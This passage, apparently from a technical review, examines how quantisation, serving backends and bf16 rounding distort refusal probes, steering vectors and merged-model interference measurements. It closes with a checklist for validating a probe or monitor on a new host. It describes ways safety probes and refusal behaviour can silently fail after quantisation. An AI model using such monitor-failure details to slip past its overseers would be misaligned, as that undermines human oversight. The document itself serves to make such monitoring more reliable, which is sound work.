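Differences between backends, rather than quantisation, may explain some of the lost refusals. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp versions through Ollama but used separate software for AWQ and for GPTQ, so the backend may have changed along with the number format. Llama 3.2 1B gained almost the same amount of measured quality under both 4-bit methods, 8.3 and 8.5 points, which is suspicious because rounding rarely improves a model that much. A shared change in settings could produce this pattern. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama adds a repetition penalty and an extra start token by default, so the refusal results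 need repeating with one backend and the same input tokens.

| Measure | Result after quantisation | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUC | Median fall of 0.002 to 0.006 | All scores shifting past the threshold |
| Cosine of the refusal direction | Above 0.97 | Hidden states moving along the direction |
| Output quality | Stable or better in seven of eleven 4-bit versions | Loss of refusals |
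| Perplexity | 5.6% better at 7 bits | Changes in weak features |
| Feature correlation | Above 0.9 for 81% of features at 7 bits | A feature becoming uniformly weaker |

### When rounding swamps a small difference

Some research depends on small differences between hidden states, and rounding can then supply most of the signal. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, ran into this while studying merged models. Merging adds the weight changes from two fine-tuned models, A and B, to the base model they share. To measure how the two interfere, Zhu compares four hidden states:

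$$I = h^{AB} - h^{A} - h^{B} + h^{\text{base}}$$

If the two changes were additive, $I$ would be zero. Zhu also fed the same input to all four versions of a block to measure how much interference that block creates by itself.

In bf16, the calculated value was between 0.0101 and 0.0116 under all twelve conditions, so it looked like a universal constant. When Zhu repeated the calculation on the same inputs with the blocks in fp32, the values fell to between 14% and 23% of the bf16 values and varied by a factor of 3.4 between conditions. The bf16 and fp32 vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a median cosine of 0.15 to 0.24.

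If the bf16 result is the true vector plus unrelated rounding noise, the cosine between the bf16 result and the true vector should equal the true vector's length divided by the bf16 result's length. That ratio was 0.14 to 0.23, very close to the measured cosines, so rounding noise accounts for nearly all of the bf16 result.

If rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over one rounding step, each has a standard deviation of 0.29 steps. An interaction computed by adding and subtracting four rounded values then has an error with a standard deviation of 0.58 steps. For bf16 values between 1 and 2, that is 0.0045, so a true interaction of 0.001 would be less than a quarter of the noise. In an outlier channel with values near 1,000, the noise would be about 2.3.

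Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise if the researcher averages the signed differences before measuring the length. Averaging the lengths of the individual differences doesn't help, because noise makes nearly every vector longer. Comparisons between conditions are safer. Zhu found that the rounding contribution was about the same in every condition, so subtracting one condition from another cancelled it.

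### Checking a probe or steering vector on a new host

These results suggest an order for the checks, starting with the errors that are easiest to mistake for numerical noise:

1. Send both hosts the same token numbers, and confirm that neither has added a start token or applied its own prompt template. For generated text, use teacher forcing with the output of one host.
2. Record the hidden state at the same token and the same point in the network. "Layer 12" can mean the input to a block on one host and its output on another. Convert the values to fp32 before subtracting them.
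3. Measure how much the original host disagrees with itself. Identical batches should normally give identical bits. Then vary the batch size, and use the resulting differences as the baseline for the new host.
4. Run the unchanged probe on both sets of hidden states and count the examples whose verdict changes, separately for each direction. Report this count beside accuracy and AUC.
5. Keep the original threshold and count the missed cases and false alarms. Then plot the new scores against the old ones. If the points follow a line with a slope near 1 that has moved up or down, a new threshold should be enough. A slope well below 1 suggests a weaker signal, which may require retraining the probe.
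6. For a steering vector, compare the cosine between hosts with a split-half cosine measured on the new host, and report the number of examples and channels. Then apply the original vector there and measure the behaviour it should change.
7. Let both hosts generate freely and repeat the count of changed verdicts, separating texts that matched from texts that diverged. If the model is quantised, test refusals directly as well.

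If the verdicts are stable in step 4 but change in step 7, the cause is the generated text. In that case, Khatri suggests either using batch-invariant kernels or reprocessing the finished text on one fixed host before applying the probe.

The number of examples limits what these checks can establish. If no verdict changes in $N$ independent examples, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be as high as about $3/N$ at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples. The threshold test needs even more examples when false alarms are rare. A monitor that flags 1% of harmless prompts flags only about ten in a thousand, too few to tell whether that rate has changed by half.
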